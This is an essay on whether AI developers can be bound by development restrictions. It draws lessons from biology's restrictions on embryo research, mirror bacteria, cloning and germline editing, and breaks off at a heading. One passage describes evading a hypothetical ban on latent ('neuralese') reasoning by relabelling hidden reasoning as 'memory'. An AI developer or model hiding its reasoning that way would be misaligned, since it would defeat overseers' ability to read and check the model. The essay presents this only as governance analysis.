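# Can developers be held to restrictions on building particular kinds of AI systems?

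## What these restrictions are and how to tell whether one has held

A restriction, in the governance of science and technology, is a rule or promise not to build or study a particular kind of thing. Biologists have worked under such restrictions for about fifty years. Restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) are newer, and many are still only proposals. One of the best known is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

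Both texts propose a moratorium, a restriction that lasts until a date or until stated conditions hold. The 2023 letter proposed one for a stated period, while the 2025 statement proposed one that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.

### What a restriction forbids

A rule on the use or sale of an AI system does not restrict its development. If a law forbids employers to let an AI model reject job applicants, the model still exists and its developer may keep improving it. The 2023 letter called for a restriction on development instead. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause covered the training of larger models and not the systems already on the market. The difference matters for enforcement because use tends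 to have witnesses, such as the rejected applicant who complains, while development happens inside a company's own data centres.

Restrictions on building AI systems can target a model's architecture or its capability. A model's architecture is its design, meaning how its parts connect and how information passes through them. A ban on models that reason in internal numbers instead of readable text (latent reasoning, often called "neuralese") restricts architecture, and an inspector who could see the design could check it before training began. Capability is what a model can do, whatever its design. The proposed ban on superintelligence restricts capability, which nobody can determine from the design alone. The developer has to predict it, or else build the model and test it, by which time the forbidden system may already exist.

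Drafts easily slip from one measure to another. The pause letter referred to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a measure of capability, but the FAQ published nine days later referred to models "larger than GPT-4", a measure of size. Outsiders could not have checked size either, because OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4's training private, as Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out. Size has since become a worse guide to capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A 2023 ban on larger models would now allow much of what it was meant to stop.

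### How a frontier model is made, and where a rule could bite

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It first collects and cleans enormous quantities of text, images and other data. It then pre-trains the model, a network of simple processing units, using software that adjusts the strength of the connections between units whenever the model makes a mistake. These strengths are called the weights, and anyone with a copy of them has, for practical purposes, the model. Most leading models share one architecture, the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Laws often set thresholds based on training compute, the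 number of arithmetic operations used in training. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. Many models learn at this stage to write a chain of thought, the text a model produces on its way to an answer. Finally, the developer adds filters and tools and releases the result, either closed, so customers reach it through the company's servers, or open-weight, so anyone can download it.

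Pre-training is the easiest stage to regulate because it needs so much hardware, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles it out as particularly sensitive to policies on compute and data. A restriction on an architecture has to apply earlier, when engineers settle the design. Post-training needs less compute and more labour, so a rule that covers only giant clusters of chips may miss it. A restriction on release applies late and leaves a gap, because a company can run a model internally without releasing it, and outsiders know little about such systems. Once a developer has released a model's weights openly, it cannot take them back.

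Developers can also use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it lets others catch up cheaply. Even if every developer obeyed a restriction on the largest training runs, a forbidden capability that one leading model already had could still spread through smaller training runs.

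### Four instruments

A restriction can be based on a pledge, a funding condition, a national law or a treaty. These differ mainly in whom they apply to and what happens to someone who ignores them.

A pledge is a promise that researchers themselves make. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on gene-splicing experiments until the hazards were better understood. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes the result as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of molecular biology. In AI, more than 5,000 signatories have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which holds that nobody should let a machine decide to take a human life. Pledges are quick to make, and the penalty for breaking one is mostly embarrassment.

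A laboratory that breaks a funding condition can lose its grant. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the biologists' safety recommendations into guidelines for the gene-splicing research it funded. Such conditions don't constrain a laboratory that doesn't want the grant, and frontier developers get their money from investors and customers.

National law applies to everyone in the country, whoever pays them, and the government can enforce it by fining people or closing a laboratory, but it stops at the border. A treaty can cover many countries, but it binds governments, and each must then implement it through its own laws and inspectors. Governments must also consent to the terms, and Raustiala (2000) argues in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that this shapes what treaties contain, because states can ensure that they comply by agreeing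 only to undemanding terms.

Proposals often combine instruments. The pause letter called for laboratories to stop voluntarily, publicly and verifiably, and for governments to impose a moratorium if they would not.

### Compliance, erosion and evasion

Compliance means that the people and companies under a restriction do not do what it forbids, although some of them could. Erosion means that the restriction is loosened, reinterpreted, or removed, so that what it forbade becomes allowed. Evasion means that someone does the forbidden thing in secret, under another name, or where the restriction does not apply.

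Under a ban on latent reasoning, a developer whose engineers know how to build a latent-reasoning model but keep training models that reason in text is complying. If the regulator decides that a short written summary after the fact counts as readable reasoning, the ban has eroded. If the developer moves the work to a subsidiary in a country without the ban, or relabels the hidden reasoning as "memory", it is evading the ban.

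The words "although some of them could" make this stricter than ordinary legal usage. Raustiala defines compliance as a match between behaviour and a rule, whatever the cause. He uses a separate word, effectiveness, for the change in behaviour that the rule brings about. Meyer, in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, defines effectiveness by comparing what a state does under the law with what it would have done without it.

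A restriction's effectiveness doesn't always match how widely it is obeyed. Most drivers break speed limits, yet the limits slow them down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a standard of "reasonable" driving, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months. A speed limit that people half obey is therefore still worth having. Partial compliance is less useful when the restriction is on building an AI system. If the first copy could do the damage, or if anyone could download it, one breach may defeat the purpose of everyone else's compliance, which would then only have delayed the harm.

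These terms apply only once a restriction binds someone, and the pause proposed in 2023 never did. It was a request, made in a letter to laboratories. Development seemed, if anything, to speed up afterwards, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, went on to launch an AI company of his own, as Harvard International Review recounts. No moratorium was broken, because the laboratories had not accepted one. A drafter can conclude from this that asking failed, but not how a pause would have fared once the laboratories had agreed to it.

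### A rule that nobody could yet break

Even where a restriction did bind people, its record is easy to misread. The most common mistake is to credit the restriction for years when what it banned was impossible.

Suppose that in year 0 forty countries ban the making of a synthetic organism that nobody yet knows how to make. In year 29 a reviewer finds no breaches. In year 30 a new technique enables three laboratories to make the organism, and in year 33 one of them does. The ban lasted thirty-three years, but only the last three tested whether people would obey it, because nobody could break it before then. Those years gave nine laboratory-years of opportunity (three laboratories, three years each) and one breach. At that rate, ten able laboratories would break the ban about once a year. One breach is thin evidence for a rate, but the reviewer in year 29 had no evidence about whether laboratories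 would obey the ban once they could break it.

Real treaties show a milder form of this. For most of their history, the international whaling agreements set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so reported compliance was nearly perfect but the agreements changed almost nothing. Raustiala adds that after the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states met many of their environmental commitments perfectly because their economies had collapsed and their factories were polluting less.

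Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that a good record of compliance with an easy restriction is poor evidence that a demanding one would hold. They illustrate this with a school board member who favours budget cuts. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the wrong notes, finds no difference, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and most treaties, on this account, ask for only modest departures from what the parties would have done anyway. More demanding treaties need enforcement as well as goodwill. In the paper's model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of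 two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cuts deepen. These figures are specific to the model, but the warning about easy restrictions applies more widely.

It is also possible to conclude too readily that a technology was never built because nobody could build it. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas collects cases of technologies that governments and inventors delayed or gave up, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. He argues that technologies nobody built get little attention later, and readers assume they would never have worked. A restriction can also help delay the ability to build something by driving away money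 and talent. Inventors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. So the claim that nobody could have built something needs its own evidence about who was close, what they lacked, and why they did not get it.

### Breaches that nobody knows about

A list of known breaches leaves out any that were never discovered. In whaling, for example, the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch data, and its whalers may have gone well over the quotas in years when the official figures showed compliance.

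The absence of known violations is little evidence that a restriction has held unless someone has estimated how likely a violation was to be discovered. If each secret breach has a one-in-four chance of being discovered, three separate breaches will all stay hidden about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The chance of discovery may be low for AI models used only inside the companies that made them.

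### Moratoria that end as planned

A moratorium that ends on its set date, or once its conditions are met, has worked as intended. If the laboratories had accepted the six-month pause proposed in 2023 and resumed training in the seventh month, they would have complied fully. The restriction would have eroded if they had resumed in month four, or agreed in month two that some favoured project did not count.

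It is easier to tell whether a restriction has held if it ends on a set date than if it ends when a condition is met. For example, the 2025 statement on superintelligence makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting its proposed ban, but its short text doesn't specify how much support is enough or who decides. If a government adopted the ban and later lifted it, supporters of the decision could plausibly argue that the ban had ended as planned, and opponents that it had been eroded.

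### Why look to biology

AI researchers and campaigners drew the comparison with biology themselves. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting on AI at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of gene splicing. Harvard International Review called the choice of place "no coincidence". *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the institute's own account, describes how the organisers surveyed the participants, revised a draft list of principles in small groups, and kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported.

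The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains 23 principles and now has 5,720 signatures. None of the principles bans building any kind of AI system outright. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating cycle. Principle 23 allows the development of superintelligence, provided it serves widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity. The demand to stop came later, in the 2023 letter, which cited the 2017 principles. A footnote in the letter said that society had already paused other dangerous technologies and gave four examples, all from biology: human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that descendants inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new abilities) and eugenics. The footnote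 did not discuss how well any of those pauses had held.

Blue and Hogan think the whole Asilomar lineage is a bad one because it lets the people who develop a technology, and often stand to profit from it, set the terms on which everyone else discusses it. They quote a warning from Berg himself that such self-government depends on scientists from publicly funded institutions acting early; once company scientists dominate the research, "it will simply be too late". This is a serious objection to copying the 1975 meeting, but a much weaker one to studying what happened to biology's restrictions, which is a question of fact.

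Biology is a reasonable first place to look for that purpose. Much of arms control, the obvious alternative, concerns finished weapons held by governments. Biology's restrictions applied to research itself, much of it civilian, in a field where methods spread through publication and the same experiment can lead to a medicine or a catastrophe. Biologists and governments have tried all four instruments, and in several cases the forbidden work became possible while the restriction was still in force, so we can check whether it held. The comparison is weakest on commercial pressure, because AI developers already have plenty to sell, and Maas notes that restraint has come more easily when a technology needed long development and offered nothing profitable along the way.

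The cases are the 14-day limit on growing human embryos, mirror bacteria, human cloning, germline editing, recombinant DNA, bird flu experiments, the American funding rules for stem cells and dangerous viruses, and the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

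## Defining what is forbidden: the 14-day embryo rule and mirror bacteria

The 14-day rule forbids scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The Ethics Advisory Board, a US government committee, proposed the limit in 1979, the year after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born. In Britain, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the same limit in 1984, and Parliament wrote it into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Most countries that permit embryo research have since adopted it, either in law or in guidelines.

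### Why day 14

By day 14 an embryo in the womb has normally finished implanting. At about that time a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body's axis will form. An embryo can split into identical twins before then but hardly ever afterwards, so some ethicists treat the streak as the point when the embryo becomes one definite individual. People who disagreed about the moral status of embryos could still agree on day 14 as the limit for research.

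Warnock also wanted a limit that would be easy to police. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". She admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but said the committee had not chosen it at random. A laboratory records when it mixed the egg and sperm, and an inspector can check that record without taking a view on when life begins. If Parliament had instead banned research on embryos old enough to matter morally, people would have argued at every inspection about what age that was.

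The Act also has a biological test. According to a summary by the HFEA (the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, Britain's regulator), research must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak test covers embryos that develop unusually fast, while the day count provides a clear limit when embryologists disagree about whether they can see a streak.

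### A limit that nobody could reach until 2016

For most of its history, the rule did not limit what researchers could do. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, points out that for decades nobody knew how to keep a human embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. In 2016 two teams, at the University of Cambridge and the Rockefeller University in New York, grew embryos to 12 or 13 days and then ended the experiments. The New York team did so even though no US federal statute sets a limit.

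The evidence that scientists obey the British Act therefore comes only from the ten years since 2016, not from the 26 years before. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, reports that laboratories now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, whereas previously the embryos would have died anyway. How much researchers give up by complying is less certain. The law firm Bristows, in *Human embryo research*, describes growing embryos for more than two weeks as feasible since 2016, while the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) says only that research past day 14 looks "increasingly feasible".

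The rule may also discourage research that it permits. The Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British fertility and genetics charity, argues that the limit deters projects that would approach day 14, because permission and funding for them are harder to get. PET supports extending the limit, so it has a reason to stress the drawbacks. But the effect is plausible, since a laboratory that miscounts the days risks prosecution, and so even a precise legal limit can deter permitted work close to it.

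### Pressure to move the line

The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, had recommended that nobody grow a human embryo for more than two weeks. It relaxed that limit on 26 May 2021, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021). Instead of setting a new limit, the society let committees consider longer experiments case by case, where national law allows them, and called for public discussion of the limit. The guidelines now allowed, with approval, experiments they had previously ruled out, only five years after researchers first came close to the limit. The legal limit in Britain stayed the same, because a society's guidelines cannot amend an Act of Parliament.

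The British regulator then asked for a change in the law. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the regulator's chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the recommendation at PET's 2024 annual conference. Supporters expect research on embryos in their third and fourth weeks to help explain early miscarriages, heart defects and conditions such as spina bifida. Greely had already proposed choosing the limit by its usefulness to research. He argues that scientists need laboratory-grown embryos from the first four or five weeks because miscarried or aborted embryos from that period are very hard to obtain.

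On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council concluded the most extensive review of the rule since Parliament passed it. The council recommended a legal maximum of 30 days, which would let researchers study how the neural tube (the tissue that becomes the brain and spinal cord) closes and how the organs begin to form. Applicants wanting to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific limit for their own experiment, which the HFEA would approve, monitor and enforce as a condition of the licence. The recommendation is advice to the government, and the limit in British law is still 14 days.

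Scientists and ethicists responded the same day in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. Norah Fogarty of King's College London welcomed the council's public consultation, which included a citizens' summit of 110 people. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, was much more critical. She noted that the limit had restricted almost nobody when it was agreed, and that scientists began asking for an extension once they could see a way to go beyond it. She wondered whether it had ever been a moral constraint or just a signal to the public that some things were off limits. She also objected that the public had heard about the benefits from the people who stood to gain most.

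Smajdor's description fits the years before 2016 well, but it fits the decade since less well, because scientists who wanted to continue have kept discarding their embryos on time. Her account of where the pressure comes from is more convincing. A numerical limit becomes a practical problem for researchers once their work reaches it, and those researchers are also the experts a government will consult about moving it. The British law has at least made them argue their case in public and wait for Parliament.

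### Embryo models

Extending the limit from 14 to 30 days would not resolve how to regulate embryo models. Researchers can now get stem cells to form structures that resemble early embryos, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported models resembling a human embryo at day 14. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) gives the wording of the British rule, which counts days from when "the process of creating the embryo began". Counting days doesn't work for a model, which can skip early stages and look like a two-week embryo after much less than two weeks. A more basic problem is that the drafters of the Act were thinking of embryos that came from fertilisation, and people generally take these models to fall outside it.

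Greely treats limits on model embryos as a related but separate question, which researchers are still trying to answer. Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, introduces a framework by the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues for judging this research. As the title suggests, nobody can decide which models to restrict without first deciding why a two-week embryo deserved protection, a question that Warnock's 14-day limit had allowed everyone to leave unsettled.

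Building an embryo model does not clearly evade the rule, because people disagree about whether such a model counts as an embryo. Researchers have also published this work openly, and the models can replace real embryos in some research. Drafters should still note that scientists kept to the 14-day limit for a decade while the category it applied to became incomplete.

### Mirror bacteria and the call not to build them

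Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things almost always use only one. Chemists can make the mirror form of some of these molecules. Drug developers are interested in mirror molecules because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of them. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years.

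Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not attack them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through people, animals, crops and wild ecosystems with little to stop them.

Until recently, mirror cells were a respectable goal. Ireland (2026) writes in *Danger in the mirror* that scientists warned of the danger as early as 1992, yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that aimed to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related projects. "It's inherently incredibly cool," the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala told Zimmer (2024) of the New York Times. Zimmer also describes how Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took his worries to biosecurity experts at a large philanthropic funder.

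In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists from nine countries published a warning in the journal *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. Its central sentence was that nobody should create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous (quoted in WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). Without the quoted phrase, a laboratory could have claimed an exemption by saying its own version was safe. The group also asked funders to commit to not paying for such work and scientists to pause it, as the American Association of Immunologists, or AAI (2025), noted.

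Several of the people behind the warning had pursued mirror life themselves. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) write in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that these researchers now agree nobody should create mirror bacteria, and that they know of no one still trying. Their agreement is better evidence than support from people who never wanted to do the work. But the goal they gave up was probably more than a decade away, and they could easily turn to other projects, so nobody has had to abandon a nearly finished mirror bacterium.

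### From a warning to rules

Support for the warning has grown quickly. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety reviewed the analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings. In February 2025, a conference at Asilomar marked fifty years since the meeting on gene splicing there, and participants signed an entreaty against creating mirror life. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

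In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief, *Mirror Life*, which argued for international action, such as a dedicated global forum, to define "red lines" well before anyone can make a mirror organism. According to the biosecurity newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026), two non-governmental organisations, the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, reaffirmed in a joint statement that such organisms "should never be created".

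These texts differ on when, if ever, the restriction should end. The Asilomar entreaty would allow mirror life if research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build it, but the entreaty does not specify who would judge the evidence. The joint statement has no such exception. The difference has no practical effect today, but it could matter a great deal in twenty years if a laboratory with promising safety data asks whether the condition has been met.

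Institutions have issued more statements about mirror life than binding rules. Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating it, and one of them, Renaissance Philanthropy, published its refusal in November 2025. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The British government has committed to working on the risk, including through international discussions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, set out to recommend where governments could put safeguards. Ideas under discussion include a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the sale of mirror DNA.

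Cuéllar and colleagues acknowledge that a funder's refusal may not stop researchers, who may find someone else to pay. They estimate that an investment of $500 million to $1 billion could bring mirror bacteria closer. Most laboratories could not raise that much quietly, but a government could easily afford it.

### The finished organism or the work before it

Almost everyone in this debate would forbid the finished organism. They disagree about the research that leads towards it, most of which has other uses.

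Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants to start with a moratorium on research that specifically aims to create mirror life. He told Ireland that this was "a simple ask" and was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not adopted it. The proposal is easy to accept because it would threaten hardly anyone's current work. But whether it covers a project depends on what the researchers say their aim is. A team could do the same research to develop a way of making drugs and comply fully, and its results would be just as useful to someone with a worse aim.

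Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, would draw the line earlier. He argues in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that a line "just before the final bad outcome" comes too late, because even a small breach would then put the world at risk. He thinks the debate is easier than most, since mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the opposite. The hard part is deciding how complex something between the two can be before it should be forbidden.

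*Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, by Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed attempt to answer that. Two of the five are synthetic biologists who joined the consortium that prepared the warning, and all five oppose making mirror bacteria. They object that the warning says too little about precursor work. Readers could take it to permit everything up to the last, almost trivial step, or to forbid anything that might someday help. The second reading would rule out a great deal, because "all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge".

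They propose barriers along the way, where research would stop while scientists and the public decide whether to go on. A good barrier, they argue, has to be clear enough that nobody can cross it without noticing, and it has to mark a difference that people care about. A rule that allowed gene editing only for "serious" disease would fail on clarity, because people disagree about whether deafness is serious. A rule that allowed scientists to mix human cells into the embryos of some animals but not of more intelligent ones would fail because intelligence varies by degrees, so there is no particular reason to stop at rats rather than pigs. Their model of a barrier that works is the divide between editing body cells and editing embryos.

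For mirror life, they offer five candidates for the prohibited step, and most of the argument concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Prohibiting the creation of an ordinary ribosome from scratch would be very safe, but it would also block research on proteins and medicines unrelated to mirror life. Prohibiting a mirror ribosome would block much less of that research, and it would be "crystal clear" if someone had crossed the line, so they suggest it could serve as the prohibited step for now. The other three steps come later: enclosing mirror machinery in a cell, making a cell that cannot reproduce, and making one that cannot survive outside the laboratory. They warn that by the time anyone reached the first of these, scientists or companies might have invested too much to stop.

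Fady would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but he says he could accept one for manufacturing molecules if nobody ever put it into a cell. The rule would then restrict how owners use a mirror ribosome instead of banning it outright, and inspectors would find compliance much harder to check.

A decision point is weaker than a ban because people are meant to reconsider it, and each review gives those who want to continue another chance to win. The history of the 14-day rule suggests that they will have good arguments about patients. Devaraj and colleagues want public deliberation for this reason, and Cuéllar and colleagues note that some scientists may have a vested interest in protecting their own research, even if it would help someone make mirror bacteria.

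### Doubts about the danger and fears for useful research

Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is weak, and that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria, and thinks chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He considers drug-resistant germs the greater threat.

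The evidence on antibiotics is mostly against Perrin. Ireland reports that early computer simulations found few existing drugs that would be effective, and the WHO expects treatment options to be limited. The question of immunity is more open, and Fady's centre is offering grants for experiments that could help settle it without making anything close to a mirror organism. Perrin's doubts are a good reason to run those experiments before deciding exactly how far a ban should extend. They are a weaker reason to allow the organism itself, because the world would lose little by waiting even if he is right, whereas a mistake may be impossible to undo.

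Other critics, in medicine and biotechnology, accept the danger but fear that a wide ban would stifle new drugs. At a panel held by GESDA, a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, its senior adviser Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping frameworks that try to anticipate every danger, according to the foundation's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). *Risks of mirror bacteria*, the J. Craig Venter Institute's summary of the position behind the warning, tries to address this concern. It recommends that research on mirror molecules continue, alongside more oversight of the technologies and raw materials needed to make a mirror bacterium. How much research that oversight would cover remains unsettled.

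One option under discussion would again set a limit by counting, similar to Warnock's. Companies that make DNA to order could still sell mirror DNA containing a few genes, but the law would bar them from selling pieces that approach the length of a whole genome. A supplier can apply this limit by measuring the length of an order, without asking what the customer intends.

### Bright lines and purpose-based lines

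The drafter of a restriction has to choose between a bright line and a purpose-based line. A bright line depends on a fact that an inspector can check, such as a number of days or the presence of a particular object. A purpose-based line depends on what the rule is meant to prevent, or what the researcher is trying to achieve, so someone has to judge each case.

Bright-line rules are easier to obey and enforce, but they go out of date. Fourteen days was a reasonable proxy for a stage of development as long as every embryo came from an egg and a sperm. Model size has similarly become a less reliable guide to what an AI system can do. A rule based on purpose can cover methods that nobody had thought of when it was written, but people constantly argue over what it covers, as they have long argued over which virus experiments are dangerous enough to need special approval.

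The choice between a fixed limit and a purpose-based rule also affects where disputes are settled. Changing the British embryo limit takes an Act of Parliament, so the limit is debated rarely and in public. Under a purpose-based rule, a committee decides each application, and the members who understand it best will often be colleagues of the applicant. The Nuffield Council's proposal combines the two, with a fixed maximum of 30 days and a judgement about purpose for each project within that limit. A similar rule for mirror biology might forbid the mirror ribosome outright and have a review board assess the work leading up to it.

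The safety margin built into the fixed limit should depend on what a breach would do. A laboratory that kept an embryo until day 15 would commit a serious offence, but the regulator could close the project and the harm would end there. An escaped mirror bacterium could reproduce by itself. A ban on making one therefore needs a much wider margin than the embryo rule, which will mean forbidding some harmless and useful work.

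## Asking who gains by breaking the rule: human cloning and germline editing

A clear rule is easy to check, but its clarity doesn't determine how many people will want to break it. The restrictions on reproductive cloning and germline editing are a useful comparison because they are so similar on paper. The first forbids the birth of a child who is a genetic copy of someone else, and the second forbids making genetic changes that a child can pass on. Under both, research on embryos in a dish may be lawful, but nobody may start a pregnancy with one. Almost thirty years after the first cloning bans, there is no verified case of a cloned baby. A scientist broke the restriction on germline editing after less than three years, and companies are now raising money in the hope of making gene-edited babies legally.

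### Human cloning after Dolly

Dolly the sheep, born at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The researchers took the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from an udder cell and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Dolly was the only lamb born from the 277 eggs they made this way.

Governments reacted within weeks of the announcement in February 1997. President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off, and dozens of countries later banned it. In November 2001 Britain's High Court ruled that the Act containing the 14-day rule did not cover cloned embryos, because they do not come from fertilisation. Within three weeks Parliament had made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. French law has allowed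 prison sentences of up to thirty years since 2004. The US Congress has never passed a ban, because one side also wanted to prohibit creating cloned embryos for research and the other wanted to keep that legal.

The same disagreement prevented a treaty against reproductive cloning, even though hardly any government defended the practice. France and Germany proposed a UN convention in 2001, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for research, and Britain, Belgium and others refused. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

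Several people claimed to have cloned a human. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, but it never produced the child or a DNA test. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos made similar announcements, also without evidence.

### Why nobody has cloned a person

The law is a weak explanation, because for years a determined group could have worked in a country without a ban. Some US states, including California and Michigan, had outlawed reproductive cloning, but in the others the main legal obstacle would have been that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator, claimed authority over it.

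Stigma explains more, since no scientist with a reputation to lose has tried. But Zavos and the Raëlians sought publicity and still could not show a cloned baby. Zavos said in 2009 that he had put eleven cloned embryos into four women without a lasting pregnancy. If he was telling the truth, stigma did not deter him, and he failed for biological reasons.

In 2018, a team in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, and the results made it clearer how hard the biology is. The researchers transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogates and got two healthy infants. They also transferred 181 embryos made from adult cells into 42 surrogates, but the only two infants born alive soon died. Anyone who tried to clone a person this way would have to expect many miscarriages and some dead newborns. A team in Oregon had already derived stem cells from cloned human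 embryos in 2013, so making the embryo is no longer the obstacle.

Technical problems tend to shrink when people spend money on them, though, and in this case hardly anyone has. Companies will clone a customer's dog for around $50,000, so there is some demand for copies, but a cloned child would solve a problem that few people have. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and a bereaved parent would get a new baby who only looked like the lost one. The patient groups that lobbied for cloned embryos in stem cell research did not ask for cloned babies. Most plausibly, the physical risk stopped the few who tried, and with so few potential customers, nobody had a reason to reduce it. The bans may well have helped, but few people have wanted to break them.

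### A warning that could pass for permission

Germline editing became a practical prospect with CRISPR, a tool that biologists adapted for gene editing in 2012. CRISPR guides an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts it. The cell then repairs the cut, which changes the sequence, ideally as planned. A laboratory that can do IVF needs little extra equipment to inject CRISPR into an embryo.

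In January 2015, a group of biologists and ethicists met in Napa, California, after hearing rumours of embryo experiments in China, and that April they called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable genetic changes (Hurlbut 2015, *Limits of Responsibility*). An international summit in Washington, modelled on Asilomar, took up the question in December. Its organisers concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. They did not use the word "moratorium", and they did not assign anyone to decide whether a project met the conditions.

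In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies wrote that clinical trials of germline editing might be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight and where no reasonable alternative existed. Although a cautious scientist would read the two texts as a prohibition with an exception for the distant future, an ambitious one could read them as a list of requirements and decide for himself that he had met them.

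### How He Jiankui broke the rule

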